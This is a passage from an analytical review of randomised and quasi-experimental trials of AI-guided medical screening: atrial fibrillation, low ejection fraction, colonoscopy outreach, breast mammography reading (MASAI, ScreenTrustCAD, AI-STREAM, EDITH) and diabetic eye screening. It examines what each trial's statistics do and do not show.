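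The American cost simulation described earlier justified about 370 tests per infection, far more than the 134 here, but a diagnosis is worth much less if the patient never gets treatment. In DETECT, only 19.5% of newly diagnosed patients in the untargeted arm and 24.3% in the targeted arm reached follow-up care, and 9.1% and 9.6% had a documented cure within 18 months. The 39 additional diagnoses therefore came with about three additional cures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

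If half of the 115 people diagnosed in the targeted arm had been cured, about 57 people would have been cured, four times as many as in the untargeted arm. Improving access to treatment at these hospitals would probably have done more good than either testing policy. The trial's leaders have since tested patient navigators, staff who help people get care, and Harden reports encouraging preliminary results.

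DETECT does not show how a machine-learning model would have performed. A good model might find more infections per test than a checklist. But to find as many infections in total as untargeted screening did, it would also have to flag infected people whom the checklist missed.

### Atrial fibrillation in English general practice

The PULsE-AI trial, which ran from June 2019 to February 2021, used machine learning to choose whom to test for atrial fibrillation. *Identification of undiagnosed atrial fibrillation using a machine learning risk-prediction algorithm* (Hill, Groves and colleagues, 2022) reports the results for 23,745 patients aged 30 and over at six general practices in England, none of whom had been diagnosed with the condition. Bristol Myers Squibb and Pfizer, which sell a drug that prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, paid for the trial.

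The researchers split the patients at random, then ran the model on both arms. The model used information that general practices already hold, such as age, blood pressure, weight and past illnesses. The threshold for flagging a patient had given 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity on stored data. The model flagged 944 patients in the intervention arm and 974 in the control arm, about 8% of each. Because the researchers scored both arms, they could compare the flagged patients in one arm with those in the other.

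General practitioners removed 176 of the 944 from the invitation list, for reasons such as being housebound or dying. The practices invited the other 768 for an ECG, and asked those with a normal or unclear result to record their heartbeat at home twice a day for two weeks. Of the flagged patients invited, 255 attended and 148 completed the procedure. Flagged patients in the control arm received usual care.

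The table shows how many patients in each group had been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or a closely related rhythm problem by the end of the trial.

| | Intervention arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomised | 116 of 11,849 (0.98%) | 114 of 11,896 (0.96%) |
| Flagged patients in the final analysis | 51 of 906 (5.6%) | 48 of 974 (4.9%) |
| Flagged patients who attended | 24 of 255 (9.4%) | no equivalent group |

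The first two rows are fair comparisons, and neither shows a clear difference. Hill and colleagues also compared the 9.4% among attenders with the 4.9% among all flagged controls, and concluded that attenders were twice as likely to get a diagnosis. That comparison is not randomised, and it overstates what the testing achieved because ordinary care found 11 of the 24 cases. Hill and colleagues give an NNS of 12, but counting only the 13 cases that the trial's tests found gives about 20.

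### How low uptake dilutes the gain

Suppose testing raises the diagnosis rate among people who attend by g percentage points, and a share u of those flagged attend. Then:

Gain among everyone flagged = u × g

In PULsE-AI, 28% of flagged patients attended testing. If testing caused the entire 4.5-point gap between attenders and controls, the expected gain among all flagged patients was 28% × 4.5, or about 1.3 points. Across the whole intervention arm, including the majority of patients whom the model had not flagged, the expected gain was about 0.1 points.

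A trial would need roughly 5,000 flagged patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the diagnosis rate from 4.9% to 6.2%. PULsE-AI had fewer than 1,000, so its result is compatible with either a worthwhile gain or none. The confidence interval for the odds of diagnosis in flagged patients runs from 23% lower than in the control arm to 73% higher.

The trial's longer duration further reduced the measured gain. The researchers had planned a six-month trial and expected diagnoses in 0.7% of flagged controls, but the pandemic extended it to 20 months and the figure reached 4.9%. Over a longer period, ordinary care finds some of the cases that screening would have found sooner, so the difference in total diagnoses between the two groups shrinks. Earlier diagnosis might still help those patients, but a count at the end of the trial cannot measure that benefit.

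The model ranked patients well. Across both arms, doctors diagnosed 5.3% of flagged patients and 0.6% of the others. But the others, a much larger group, accounted for 131 of the 230 diagnoses, so even perfect uptake would have left most of these cases outside the programme. The Mayo study of atrial fibrillation could not measure the loss from low uptake, because everyone it monitored had already agreed to take part.

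Later summaries have sometimes made PULsE-AI look more successful than it was. The review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* says that AI "consistently improved diagnostic rates" across seven trials, including PULsE-AI. *AI-Powered Precision* cites a projection of 45,493 new diagnoses among 3.3 million high-risk people, at a cost of £3,994 per QALY. The projection implies a gain of 1.4 percentage points, twice the difference between the flagged groups in the trial.

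### Electrocardiograms and weak heart function

Patients in the EAGLE trial, which the Mayo Clinic ran in 2019 and 2020, were already having an ECG for another reason, so the trial did not depend on invitations. None had known heart failure. Software checked each ECG for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The condition may cause no symptoms at first, and doctors confirm it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

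The researchers randomised teams of clinicians instead of individual patients, because alerts about some of a doctor's patients might have changed how that doctor treated the rest. The software read ECGs in both arms, but only clinicians in the intervention arm saw the results. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that a positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and that clinicians got a reminder if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason.

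The trial's main outcome was an ejection fraction of 50% or less. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the more serious cases, at 40% or less.

| | Alerts | No alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,573 | 11,068 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 49.6% of 692 | 38.1% of 664 |
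| Ejection fraction of 40% or less found | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The alerts led to about 80 additional echocardiograms among flagged patients. In both arms, roughly 22% of the flagged patients who were scanned had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, so the additional scans would have found about 18 cases. The intervention arm had about 30 more cases than expected from the control arm's rate. The rest of these extra cases were in patients the software had not flagged. No alert had prompted their scans, so chance may explain the difference.

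The dilution formula helps explain why EAGLE found a difference and PULsE-AI did not. In EAGLE, the alerts led to a scan for only about 12 in every 100 flagged patients, whereas 28 in every 100 attended testing in PULsE-AI. But each additional scan in EAGLE had about a 22% chance of finding disease, compared with 5% for each person tested in PULsE-AI. EAGLE also counted diagnoses made within 90 days, which left ordinary care little time to make the same diagnoses.

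Thao and colleagues estimate that the alerts cost $27,858 per QALY, well below the usual American limit of $100,000. They took the detection rates from the trial but estimated the health benefits by simulating patients' later lives.

### Trials since 2025

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer randomised trial of the same idea among hospital inpatients in Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines that trial with EAGLE and a trial among pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Across the 37,467 people in the three trials, AI screening raised new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less by 36% (plausible range 12% to 64%), or one additional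 diagnosis for about every 204 people screened. In the two trials where doctors decided whom to scan, the number of echocardiograms hardly changed.

The combined figure should be read with some caution. Every woman in the AI arm of the Nigerian trial had an echocardiogram, so some of the additional diagnoses may have come from scanning more people. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as high in their text but low in their formal grading, and the lower rating seems fairer. The clinicians also knew which arm they were in, which is hard to avoid when the intervention is an alert.

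In the Taiwanese trial, the alerts worked mainly by sending more high-risk patients to heart specialists (29.3%, compared with 23.5% under usual care). *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither this trial nor EAGLE was designed to show that patients benefited.

*Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Trials* (Boustani, 2025) describes a trial that applied machine learning to patients' existing health records to detect dementia. The trial randomly assigned nine American clinics with 5,325 patients. Six clinics used either the algorithm alone or the algorithm with a patient questionnaire, and three continued with usual care. *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* reports that the odds of a new dementia diagnosis were 31% higher in clinics using both tools than in usual-care clinics. That comparison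 cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the questionnaire. With only nine clinics, a few unusually attentive doctors could also have affected the result.

More results should follow from HEART-AI, a randomised trial described in *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*. Its researchers expect AI-based selection to double the rate at which doctors diagnose structural heart disease within 90 days.

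### Comparing patients on either side of a cutoff

A health service that has already adopted a model may not want to randomise its patients. If it calls everyone above a fixed cutoff score and nobody below it, researchers can use regression discontinuity instead. Patients just above the cutoff have almost the same risk as patients just below it, but only the first group gets a call. A jump in outcomes at the cutoff is therefore probably an effect of the call.

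*Cancer Screening Outreach Guided by Machine Learning* (2026), by Park, Chan and colleagues, applies this method to bowel cancer screening at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. Since 2019, Geisinger has used a model from Medial EarlySign, whose software featured in the Becker's ASC report. Each week, the model scores patients who are overdue for screening and have just had a blood count. A nurse phones those who score 0.150 or more, tells them they are at higher risk than normal and offers to book a colonoscopy.

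A simple comparison would be misleading. Flagged patients were about five years older than the others, and 12.1% of them died within two years, compared with 7.9%. The researchers instead estimated the jump at the cutoff:

Outcome = constant + τ × flag + trend in the score + error

The flag is 1 for patients who score at or above 0.150 and 0 for those below. The trend is a line fitted separately on each side, with most weight on scores near the cutoff. The researchers also adjusted for age, sex, race and insurance. The term τ is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

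| Outcome | Rate just below the cutoff | Estimated jump |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy within three months | 2.8% | +6.0 points |
| Colonoscopy within six months | 5.9% | +6.9 points |
| Death within two years | 14.3% | −6.2 points |

The outreach roughly tripled the share of patients who had a colonoscopy within three months, but about 87% of flagged patients near the cutoff still did not have one within six months. INFORMS's *AI-Guided Outreach Increased Cancer Screenings and Reduced Mortality, New Study Finds* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, says patients were "6% more likely" to have a colonoscopy, which confuses percentage points with per cent.

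### Could the outreach have saved that many lives?

For every 100 people flagged, the estimates imply about seven additional colonoscopies and six fewer deaths, so nearly every additional colonoscopy would have had to save a life within two years to explain the lower number of deaths.

The estimated 6.2-point fall in mortality is far more than bowel cancer could account for. Among flagged patients who had a colonoscopy, 6.4% had cancer, so seven additional colonoscopies per 100 people flagged would find about 0.4 cancers. If all of those patients would otherwise have died within two years, and all survived, mortality would fall by 0.4 points. The estimate is 14 times as large, and even the low end of its confidence interval, about 0.9 points, is twice as large. Removing growths before they become cancerous also saves lives, but mostly after those two years.

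Park and colleagues suggest that the calls may also have led to earlier diagnosis of other cancers, because the model's scores partly reflect the risk of those cancers too. They had no data on causes of death. Their exploratory analysis found no strong evidence that even bowel cancer was diagnosed earlier, though it covered only 82 cases.

A more likely explanation is how the researchers selected the sample. Before phoning anyone, a nurse checked each flagged patient's record and removed people who had died, were in hospital or were having chemotherapy. Park and colleagues' online appendix shows that the study excluded 270 flagged scores for reasons like these. Nobody checked the records of patients below the cutoff, so equally sick people stayed in that group.

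The 270 exclusions were about 15% of flagged scores. If the share was similar near the cutoff, the outreach had no effect on deaths, and half of the excluded patients died within two years, the death rate among the flagged patients left in the study would be (14.3 − 7.5) ÷ 0.85, or 8.0%. The exclusions alone would then produce a gap of 6.3 points, almost exactly the published estimate. A death rate of one half is high, but the excluded patients were in hospital, on chemotherapy or already dead.

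Flagged patients near the cutoff also had about one fewer visit to blood and cancer specialists over two years, from an average of 1.5. Park and colleagues suggest that earlier diagnosis might explain the fall, but removing chemotherapy patients from one side of the cutoff would also cause it. The researchers' checks might not reveal this problem, because they compared age, sex, race and insurance on the two sides, none of which measures how ill a person is. Repeating the analysis with the excluded patients put back would test whether their removal caused the fall.

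The finding on uptake is much more reliable. Even if none of the excluded patients had a colonoscopy, including them would reduce the three-month gain from 6.0 points to about 4.7. But health services should not base their plans on Park and colleagues' projection that a national programme could save 263,000 lives, because that projection depends on the mortality estimate.

### To whom the Geisinger result applies

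The estimates describe patients with scores close to 0.150. They do not show how patients with much higher scores respond, although cancer is more common among them. About 95% of the people in the study were white. All were aged 51 to 75, overdue for screening and recently in contact with a doctor who had ordered a blood test. People who rarely see a doctor would not have had a score.

The study also compares a phone call with no phone call. Patients just above and just below the cutoff have nearly the same risk, so the jump in uptake shows that the nurses' calls worked, but not that the model chose patients better than a simple rule would have. *Toward Precision Colorectal Cancer Screening*, a 2026 review, still lists the effects of blood-count tools on uptake and patient outcomes as needing prospective evaluation. Geisinger could test its model by randomly assigning some of the nurses'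 calls to a list chosen another way, such as the oldest overdue patients first, and comparing the numbers of cancers found from each list.

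## Randomised and paired trials of AI reading in breast screening

Trials of methods for choosing whom to test can lose most of their effect when people do not attend. In a trial of AI reading, the women have already had their mammograms, and researchers change only who or what reads them.

### Double reading, and where software can enter it

In Sweden, as in Britain, two radiologists read every mammogram. Swedish radiologists call their version of arbitration a consensus discussion. The second reader sees the first reader's opinion in some programmes but not in others. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings.

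Software can replace a reader, sort mammograms by risk, mark suspicious areas, or send the highest-scoring cases straight to discussion or recall, whatever the readers think. The more of these jobs a programme combines, the harder it is to tell which one changed the results.

### Three readers for every mammogram in Stockholm

In a paired trial, researchers compare readings of the same women's images with and without AI. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues describe one such trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023). It included 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and software from Lunit independently read every mammogram. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it while viewing the software's scores and marks. The researchers could then work out what each combination of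 readers would have found.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Recalls per cancer | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the software raised detection by 4% (plausible range 0% to 9%) and cut recalls by 4%. The difference in detection comes from 27 women. The software flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the second radiologist flagged eight that the first radiologist and the software missed, for a net gain of 11.

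Pairing makes such a small difference measurable. If the 261 and 250 cancers had come from two separate groups of 55,581 women, the plausible range would have run from 12% fewer cancers to 24% more, because one group might have had more cancers to begin with.

The trial's main aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Dembrower and colleagues set the margin at 15% fewer cancers detected, because an earlier study had found a gap of that size in sensitivity between the best and worst quarters of radiologists. The result was well within this margin.

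The discussion panels treated the software's flags more sceptically than a colleague's. Subtracting the columns shows that the software alone flagged 1,898 women, of whom the panels recalled 87 (5%), and 19 of those recalled were found to have cancer. The second radiologist alone flagged 1,030, of whom the panels recalled 160 (16%), and eight were found to have cancer. Women recalled after a flag from the software alone were therefore about four times as likely to be found to have cancer, which suggests that the panels dismissed some of its correct flags. Dembrower and colleagues think the panels tended to dismiss these flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. The arbitration panels in the AIMS study behaved similarly.

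The software alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. But radiologists still discussed 3,162 cases under "AI alone". The panels also saw the software's output for every case, so the two-radiologist results do not quite reflect ordinary care. Lunit partly funded the study.

### One radiologist, before and after seeing the software's marks

South Korea's national programme uses a single reader, so software there adds a second opinion rather than replacing a second reader. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2025) studied 24,543 women at six university hospitals. A breast radiologist read each mammogram and recorded an initial decision that could not be changed. The radiologist then saw the software's score and marks and recorded a final decision.

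Radiologists found 123 cancers unaided and 140 with the software, a rise of 14%. The recall rate hardly changed, at 4.48% of women without the software and 4.53% with it. There were 17 more cancers found but only 13 more recalls, so the software must also have led radiologists to drop some unnecessary recalls.

This design has a weakness that ScreenTrustCAD avoided. The same radiologist made both decisions, so some of the gain may have come from looking twice. A radiologist who expects help from AI may also be less thorough on the first reading. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which information changed a radiologist's mind.

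The additional cancers were mostly of the less dangerous kinds. Among cancers with known features, the counts were the same with and without the software for those that had spread to the lymph nodes (14), the more aggressive molecular subtypes (18) and the highest grade of the most common invasive type (16). Both earlier detection and overdiagnosis would produce this pattern.

### Why later cancers need separate groups

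One way to tell whether the extra cancers would have caused harm is to count interval cancers, the ones diagnosed between screening rounds. Finding the extra cancers should reduce that number if they would soon have caused symptoms, and leave it unchanged if they would never have caused harm.

A paired trial cannot compare interval cancer rates with and without AI. When the software in the Stockholm trial found a cancer that both radiologists had missed, the woman was treated, so nobody can observe whether it would have become an interval cancer under ordinary double reading. Every woman's mammograms were read both with and without the software, so the women who later develop interval cancers cannot be split into separate groups. Researchers can check afterwards whether the software had flagged their mammograms, but a flag that a panel dismissed does not show that a recall would have found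 the cancer. AI-STREAM has the same limit. Its follow-up results, due after 2026, will give an interval cancer rate for women whose radiologist used AI, but there is no comparison group.

In a randomised trial, each woman's images are read by only one method, so later cancers can be compared between the groups. Because the women are assigned at random, any difference beyond chance comes from the method of reading. A randomised trial needs more women than a paired trial to reach the same precision.

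### How MASAI used the scores

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southern Sweden was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out.

1. A radiographer took the mammogram, and the imaging system then assigned it to a group at random. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which.
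2. In the AI group, a product called Transpara scored the mammogram from 1 to 10. Its developers had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of mammograms at each level.
3. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second could see the first's opinion, as is usual in the region.
4. Radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first without the software's marks and then with them.
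5. The system labelled roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
6. Radiologists made every decision to recall, and could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

The software never analysed the control group's images. The same 16 radiologists read images from both groups, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

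Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected them to be more alert when reading a high-scoring mammogram and less inclined to recall a woman with a low score. The trial therefore tested triage, scores, marks and recall instructions together, and cannot show how much each contributed.

The table covers 39,690 women in the AI group of the safety analysis, which the researchers had planned to run once about 80,000 women had joined. It excludes 306 women whose mammograms the software could not score and who had ordinary double reading instead.

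| Score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7% of women with the top score had 85% of the cancers found. Of the 490 women labelled extra high risk, 136 had cancer. At the low end of the scores, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms for each cancer they found.

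Every woman in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the trial did not test leaving the lowest-scoring mammograms to the software alone. Doing so would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of 244 cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study on stored images in which a similar approach would have reduced reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

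Details such as the software version, the failed cases and what readers could see determine what a trial has tested. CONSORT-AI extends the standard reporting checklist for randomised trials to cover trials of AI, and STARD-AI is the equivalent for accuracy studies.

### More cancers found with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers that appeared in the following two years.

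| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, an increase of 29% (plausible range 9% to 51%). The researchers would have considered stopping the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. False alarms were almost equal in the two groups, so nearly all the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis.

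The number of readings fell by 44%, or 48,444. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but at their assumed rate of 50 mammograms an hour, it comes to about 970 radiologist hours. The same change both saved labour and increased detection, which did not happen in the AIMS reader study.

### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

MASAI's primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which matter because they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found by screening and because readers missed some of them. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Others were hard to see or had grown since, so most interval cancers would still occur even with excellent reading.

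Single reading of most mammograms might have caused more of them. The trial was designed to rule out a large increase, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20, weighing the risk against the reading saved. At the control group's rate, 20% is one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.
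2. They counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio is 1.55 ÷ 1.76, or 0.88.
3. They calculated a 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the counts. It ran from 0.65 to 1.18, or from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.
4. The upper end, 1.18, is below 1.20. AI-supported reading is therefore non-inferior by the trial's own standard, though only just.
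5. To show that AI reduces interval cancers, the whole range would have to be below 1. It extends well above 1, so the trial did not show a reduction.

The difference was 11 women out of more than 100,000. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 41% of trials.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which correctly describes the counts. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, a causal claim that the trial does not establish.

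MASAI was also too small to settle whether AI reading reduces interval cancers. It had an 80% chance of confirming a reduction only if the true fall was nearly 40%, which is more than the share of interval cancers that look highly suspicious in hindsight. Confirming a 12% fall at these rates would take over a million women. The best single estimate is still that there was a fall, and it may well be real.

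The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers than the control group (75 versus 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 versus 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues rightly present these comparisons as descriptive. Even the last one, the largest in relative terms, is compatible with no difference, and the three categories overlap because the same cancer can be invasive, large and aggressive.

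### What the higher sensitivity means

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and this difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031). Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a rise from 60% to 71.1% among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are the hardest to read. It would be easy to take these figures as separate evidence that AI prevents interval cancers, but they depend mainly on the extra detection:

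- AI-supported reading: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Double reading: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, which the detection rate had already shown. Sensitivity calculated this way rises by the same amount whether an additional cancer found at screening is harmless or deadly.

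### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

The UK National Screening Committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) raised the concern that AI might increase overdiagnosis. MASAI's early results gave some support to this concern. The number of in situ cancers detected rose from 38 to 60. These cancers have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, and some never become dangerous.

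The full results are more reassuring. Detections of in situ cancers rose from 45 to 68, but about half of the increase was in the highest grade and none was in the lowest. Detections of invasive cancers also rose, from 217 to 270. By contrast, Lång and colleagues cite a study in which older computer-aided detection software raised detection of in situ cancers by 34% without a matching rise in invasive ones.

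But many of the additional invasive cancers were probably slow-growing, since there were 53 more in total and only 21 more of the aggressive subtypes. Finding a small, slow-growing cancer early may spare a woman more extensive treatment later, or it may lead to treatment she never needed.

Over the whole period, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Allowing for the slightly different group sizes, the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer interval cancers, a net excess of about 64. The extra cancers could be ones that the next screening round would have found anyway, ones that would have surfaced years later, or overdiagnosis, and part of the excess could be chance. The follow-up cannot yet distinguish these possibilities. Many breast cancers grow slowly, so two years is too short to expect the difference between the groups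 to even out.

The next screening round would help distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis. If AI had brought diagnoses forward, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group, provided both groups' mammograms are read the same way. If it found just as many, overdiagnosis would become a more likely explanation. Lång and colleagues also expected later rounds to show whether the high detection rate was a one-off effect of introducing a more sensitive method.

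### One region, one product and experienced readers

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praises MASAI but notes that it covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. A single unit in Malmö read all the images. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software worked equally well across racial and ethnic groups.

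The paired trials partly address this. ScreenTrustCAD used a different product and different mammography machines, AI-STREAM took place in another country with two makes of machine, and both found more cancers with AI. Observational studies, which had no random allocation, cover more settings in Germany (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) and the United States (*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026).

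Lång and colleagues expect technical differences to matter less than differences between radiologists. That may be too optimistic about thresholds. In AIMS, a newer machine from the same maker was enough to change the software's recall rate. The ScreenTrustCAD researchers used images from 2012 to 2015 to set a threshold intended to find 2% more cancers. In use, 4% more were found, so the error happened to be helpful. A programme that adopts MASAI's method with another product would need to check how many women fall above each cut-off before relying on single reading.

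Readers' experience may also affect the results. Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and the researchers did not let anyone with less than two years read alone. In an AI-STREAM simulation, general radiologists, who do not specialise in breast images, detected 95 cancers without the software and 120 with it. This was a larger gain than the specialists had, but the general radiologists' recalls also rose, from 6.3% of women to 6.9%. Less experienced readers may therefore gain more from the software but also accept more of its mistakes. Experts' reading might also change over time. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead readers to rely on AI too much, which a trial of under two years could easily miss.

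### Why there is no result on deaths

None of these trials shows that AI reading saves lives, and none was large enough to do so. The Xinhua news report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang [张], 2026) cites Cambridge University figures that Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year and that screening prevents about 1,300 deaths. If AI prevented a tenth more, or 130 deaths, a group the size of MASAI's AI arm would have about three fewer deaths, spread over many years. That difference would be too small for any trial to distinguish from the ordinary variation between two groups.

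Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute for deaths as an outcome, because a method that reduces dangerous cancers between screening rounds should eventually reduce deaths. But MASAI did not establish such a reduction, so the argument for a survival benefit depends on the additional cancers found at screening and how many of those were clinically important. The case for using AI to save radiologists' time requires only confidence that women are no worse off. Cost-effectiveness is also unresolved. MASAI's researchers planned to analyse it, but Miranda Gómez notes that the January 2026 results did not include that analysis.

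### EDITH, the British trial

Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Lund University that many Swedish regions had already begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Britain has chosen to run its own trial first. A rapid review commissioned by the UK National Screening Committee in 2021 found too little good evidence to recommend AI for reading mammograms. MASAI has since provided much better evidence, but from a programme that screens women from age 40 every 18 months to two years. The British programme invites women from about 50 to 70 every three years, so a missed cancer has longer to grow before the next mammogram.

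Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH) began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts its cost at £10 million. Researchers plan to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) sets out three arms:

- Two human readers, as now.
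- One human reader, with AI as the second reader.
- AI triage, in which one person reads low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones, with the AI result visible. Cases with a very high score always go to arbitration.

In the trial, at least one person reads every mammogram, and at least two people make the final decision about cancer. The trial randomises whole clinic days instead of individual women, probably because this is simpler for staff who read a day's mammograms together. Each centre uses one AI product, also chosen at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would include five products, which addresses one of the main objections to MASAI. When AI cannot read a mammogram, two people read it and the woman still counts in the arm she was assigned to, so the results should reflect what a programme would achieve in practice, including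 cases where the AI fails.

Before a centre starts the trial proper, two people read each mammogram for a short period and may also consult the AI result. This allows staff to check the system and get used to it, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). The threshold problem in the silent phase of AIMS shows why this period is useful.

EDITH has two primary outcomes, cancers found and women recalled. The researchers regard finding one more cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, a figure they took from MASAI. For recall, they set a non-inferiority margin of two more women recalled per 1,000. *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* also stresses keeping specificity at least as high as it is now.

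These targets leave little room for false alarms. Every additional cancer found at screening requires a recall, so an arm that finds one more cancer per 1,000 women can add at most one false alarm per 1,000 and stay within the margin. Without arbitration, the software in AIMS would have caused far more false alarms than that. Arbitration will therefore have to remove most of the software's false alarms without removing its correct flags, as the panels in AIMS and Stockholm apparently did.

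The detection target is also demanding if the researchers apply the registry's wording literally. They would need evidence that the true difference is at least one cancer per 1,000 women, not merely above zero. MASAI would not have met that standard, because its difference of 1.4 per 1,000 had a plausible range of about 0.5 to 2.3.

Interval cancers are a secondary outcome in EDITH. With about 220,000 women in each arm, the trial is much larger than MASAI, and the three-year gap between screens allows more interval cancers to appear. The stored AIMS data had 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, EDITH would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting a 12% reduction in interval cancers in one of its AI arms, or slightly less after allowing for randomisation by clinic day. It will also compare cancers found at the next screen, which should help show how much of any extra detection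 is overdiagnosis. Other outcomes include workload, cost, and results by age, ethnicity, income and breast density.

The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The timetable supports that view, because the last women are due to join in November 2028 and the three-year count of interval cancers cannot be complete before late 2031.

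## Trials in tuberculosis and diabetic eye screening that follow people to diagnosis and care

A woman recalled after a mammogram in Malmö has a breast clinic to go to and a programme that can easily contact her. In northern Tanzania, it may take weeks for a doctor to grade retinal photographs, and hospital staff then have to reach the patient by phone. *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* attributes these delays to a severe shortage of specialist eye staff, in a country with the highest age-adjusted rate of diabetes in sub-Saharan Africa.

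A programme like this may gain more from faster results than from more accurate ones, because low uptake limits how many more people a better reader can get into care. In the Kilimanjaro region's earlier screening programme, 42% of the people referred went to the hospital. At that uptake, replacing a reader who has 90% sensitivity with a perfect one would get four more of every 100 people with disease into care. Keeping the same reader but raising uptake to 60% by giving results on the day would get 16 more.

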